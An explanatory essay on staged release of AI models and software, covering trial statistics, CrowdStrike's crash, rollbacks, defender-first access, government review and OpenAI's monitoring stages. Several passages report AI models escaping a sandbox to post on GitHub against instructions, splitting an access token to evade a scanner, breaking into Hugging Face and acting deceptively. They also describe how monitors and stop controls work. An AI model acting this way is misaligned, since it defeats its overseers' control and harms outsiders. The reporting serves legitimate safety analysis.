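If a service has a billion weekly users who send three billion messages a day, a week-long trial on 1% of users covers 10 million people and 210 million messages. The table uses the earlier assumptions that users report one failure in 1,000 and that the company recognises a fault after 20 reports.

| Failure rate | Failures in the trial | Reports in the trial | Failures a day after full release |
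|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 210,000 | 210 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21,000 | 21 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,100 | 2 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 210 | probably none | 3,000 |

The company would discover a fault that affected one message in 10,000 just before the week ended, after about 20,000 failures, and could end the trial at once. If it had released the version to everyone, it would have received its 20 reports within two hours, but there would have been another 1.2 million failures during a four-day repair.

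A one-week trial with 1% of users would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million fault, because 20 reports would take nearly two years to arrive. The trial would only delay the fault's discovery. An automatic check that detected every failure would find 20 within a day, so building one would help more than lengthening the trial.

Trials are much better at detecting small changes in something common. By the formula for comparing groups, researchers need 15.8 million people in each group to detect a rise in complaints from 1% of users to 1.01%. If the comparison group is far larger than the trial group, the trial group needs only about half as many people, because nearly all the chance variation comes from the smaller group. A trial on 10 million people could therefore detect this rise. But adding users can't make up for a misleading measure, like the one used in OpenAI's trial of the flattering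 GPT-4o.

Adding users to a short trial doesn't help detect slow harms either. If an illness takes six months of use to develop, a one-week trial of any size will produce no cases. A company could release the new version but keep a small random group on the old one for a year. A group of about 80,000 would be enough to detect a rise in yearly risk from 1% to 1.1%, if the company could find out who fell ill. The company would also have to keep an outdated model running, and the comparison would miss any harm that both versions caused equally.

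A small trial can miss faults that appear only when a release is widely used. The craze for using Grok to undress women in photos spread because X's users could see one another doing it, and a trial with a scattered 1% of users might never have started one. Attackers also have less reason to study a version that few people use, so the quiet period that Clark and colleagues found after new software releases could last longer than the trial.

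### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty file to all its customers' Windows machines at once instead of in stages. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, that was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) dates the faulty file to 04:09 UTC and its corrected replacement to 05:27, 78 minutes later.

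CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July crashes to a feature added to Falcon in February, which examines how programs on a Windows machine communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 items of information, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm while the files from CrowdStrike accepted anything as the 21st item, as all 12 automated test cases and the first files sent to customers did. One of the July files was the first to require checking the 21st item. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the file with another program before sending it, but that program was also built for 21 items.

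A staged release would have worked very well here because the crash came quickly and was obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

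CrowdStrike skipped the stages because Falcon uses these files to recognise new attacks, and a customer who waits a day for a file is unprotected against those attacks for that day. The company also regarded the files as settings and tested them less than updates to the program itself. But holding a file back from 99% of the machines for an hour would have reduced protection only slightly. The company now tries each file on a small group first, then sends it to successively wider groups, pausing between them to collect data. It also made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it, extended its tests to every item, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

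Customers can now choose when and where to install these files. A hospital can protect itself by waiting a few hours, but only if other customers are willing to install them first.

### Rollback, feature switches and withdrawal

A *rollback* restores the previous version, a *feature switch* turns off one function and leaves the rest running, and a *withdrawal* removes the whole product. The provider of a hosted model can do all three without its users' help, but not always instantly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o because it moved users back gradually to avoid new problems.

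A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. If an update closed a security hole, rolling it back reopens the hole, so the company may have to choose between that hole and the fault in the update. Withdrawing the product avoids that choice but takes it away from everyone, and defenders who were using Fable 5 lost access when it was withdrawn.

None of these measures can undo what the release has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that staff had told to post its results only on Slack. The model was working on a public contest in training small language models, whose instructions were to post results on GitHub. After an hour, it found a weakness in its *sandbox*, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already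 read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak was harmless because it concerned a faster way to train a model. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted a password or instructions for a weapon.

Developers can't use any of these measures on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Before publishing the parameters, they can still release the model in stages by having staff use it, inviting testers, and running it as a hosted service for months. Publication itself can't be reversed or limited to 1% of users.

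### Releasing the smaller models first

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce spam and false news. It published only a small version when it announced the model in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI could not take back any version it had published, but it could decide after each one whether to publish the next.

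The wait gave researchers time to study misuse and build programs that recognise the model's writing. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was only mildly reassuring, because the smaller versions may not have been worth misusing, and people who spread false news rarely say how they wrote it. In August, two researchers from Brown University had already built and published their own version of the full-size model, so from then on OpenAI was delaying only its own copy.

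### Releasing to defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing. In May, it explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, so the safeguards it was waiting for were presumably already well advanced.

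About 50 partners used the restricted period to search their own software. In the first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, and several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Repairs were much slower, so the head start of about two months mainly helped partners with enough staff to act on the results. Small software projects outside the programme had no such help against the same attackers.

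Anthropic learned less from the restricted period about how the public would treat the model, because partners wanted to protect their own code and had little reason to look for jailbreaks. People began claiming bypasses of Fable 5 within three days of its launch. To learn how hostile users behave, a company has to give some of them access or pay testers to imitate them.

### Thirty days for the government

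On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days.

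Accounts differ on which release ends the 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places the access before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places it before a broader release. If Taft's account is right, the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model before the public does.

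The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, but Mondaq warns that companies may find the arrangement nearly compulsory, since refusing could invite scrutiny and damage their reputation. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, which must have made refusal look riskier. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. According to a November report in The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework early that month, so outsiders can't judge what the reviews have found.

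Thirty days of testing can't reveal rare faults. If officials sent a model 10,000 queries a day, they would send 300,000 in that time, about as many as ChatGPT received every nine seconds in August 2025. But the government wants to know what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and a few dozen serious attempts can answer much of that question.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI described its current system on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system has three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to outsiders, and it requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

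| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' work and whatever tools they connect | The same, plus investigation of suspicious accounts |

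Before staff use a model outside the sealed environment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, gives the most capable models to outside testers and reviews the alarms raised during staff use.

Staff use has revealed faults that OpenAI's tests had missed. The model that posted on GitHub also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner spotted an access token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran its program. Each step looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations,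 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked the break-in at Hugging Face to one of its own tests. The break-in happened before any release, in what should have been the safest stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. Keeping a model in the research stage protects outsiders only while the isolation holds, and a company that misjudges a model's abilities may weaken both the isolation and the monitoring.

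The company then paused some training for two weeks and widened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. After these changes, another incident occurred on 20 September, when an AI agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the work. Under the system OpenAI described in November, the work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. Staff can also use a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

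The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, and to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. OpenAI acted on the first recommendation by requiring an evaluation of Astra's behaviour before wider staff use. The second matters because a safety review can't protect people if leaders in a hurry to release a model can ignore it.

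OpenAI's reviews have stopped at least one release. In September, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. These cases show the reviews can work, but outsiders don't know how many doubtful models have passed them.

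### Waymo's measured miles

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expands one city and one type of road at a time. Exposure is easy to measure in miles because the cars record them automatically, and someone usually notices a crash. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

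Deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more miles. The recent US rate is about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Waymo has only recently driven that many miles, and it changed its software many times over those miles, so each version has driven far fewer.

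An average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that after similar incidents in May, the department had imposed a restriction and Waymo had made corrections. Construction closures make up such a small share of 270 million miles that even frequent mistakes there would hardly affect the average.

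Waymo's May corrections failed in about six months of real driving, which illustrates why a repair needs a staged release as much as a new feature does. The company responded to the November order by pausing freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was its second freeway halt of the year. City rides continued because the regulator and the company could suspend freeway rides without withdrawing the whole service.

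### The case for iterative deployment

*Iterative deployment* means releasing AI systems in small steps and using the lessons from each step to improve the next. OpenAI defends it in *How we think about safety and alignment*, arguing that people can't predict every problem from theory and that "we must test systems in the real world". Its long-running model is a strong example, because the old tests covered short tasks and earlier models gave up when they met a barrier. Repeating those tests would not have shown what a more persistent model does after an hour of failure.

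Smaller, more frequent releases also limit how much can go wrong at once. If a company kept its models secret for two years and then released the latest one, users, regulators and defenders would have to adapt to two years of change all at once. Frequent releases let them practice while the models are weaker. This is close to the early learning period that Collingridge thought technologies needed.

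Delaying a release can also harm people, though they are hard to identify. Someone whose illness a better model would have recognised never learns that the model existed but had not been released. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government's 30-day period could hold up new abilities that businesses rely on. The harm to security is easier to see. If defenders can find 10,000 serious flaws in a month with a new model, postponing their access by a month leaves those flaws in place for longer, and an attacker may get a similar model in the meantime. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for immediate public release, which would give attackers the same model before most of the flaws were fixed.

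### The case against it

Critics object most strongly to who carries the risk. People in a drug trial consent after being told the dangers, and an independent committee can stop the trial. A release to one per cent of a billion users reaches 10 million people, most of whom will never know they were in a trial. Even a consent form would not reach people at risk who had never signed up for anything, such as the women in Grok's pictures, the staff of Hugging Face and the workers on Route 101.

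Competition also shortens the stages. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that the company was giving some testers only days with its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that, around the same time, the company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones. OpenAI promised to do so cautiously and publicly, but if every company reserved that right, they could all weaken their safeguards to match the least careful one.

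More recent evidence on testing times is patchy because companies tend to publish hours of work without dates. Testers spent 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, which 30 people could do in about a month. In 2026, OpenAI needed 25 days to settle a single question about Astra, which was whether the model had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that it might have, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pause show that companies sometimes hold back despite competition, but both came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

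Critics also point out that a stage helps only if someone measures the right thing. CrowdStrike's tests never required the 21st item, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o rewarded the fault it should have caught, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was running unmonitored. A longer trial would not have helped in any of these cases. Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that each failure improves the next set of measures, as when OpenAI began testing for flattery after real use exposed it. That answer is convincing for flattery, which users noticed within days and OpenAI could reverse, but much less so for an illness that takes a year to appear, because by then the company may have released several more versions without checking for it.
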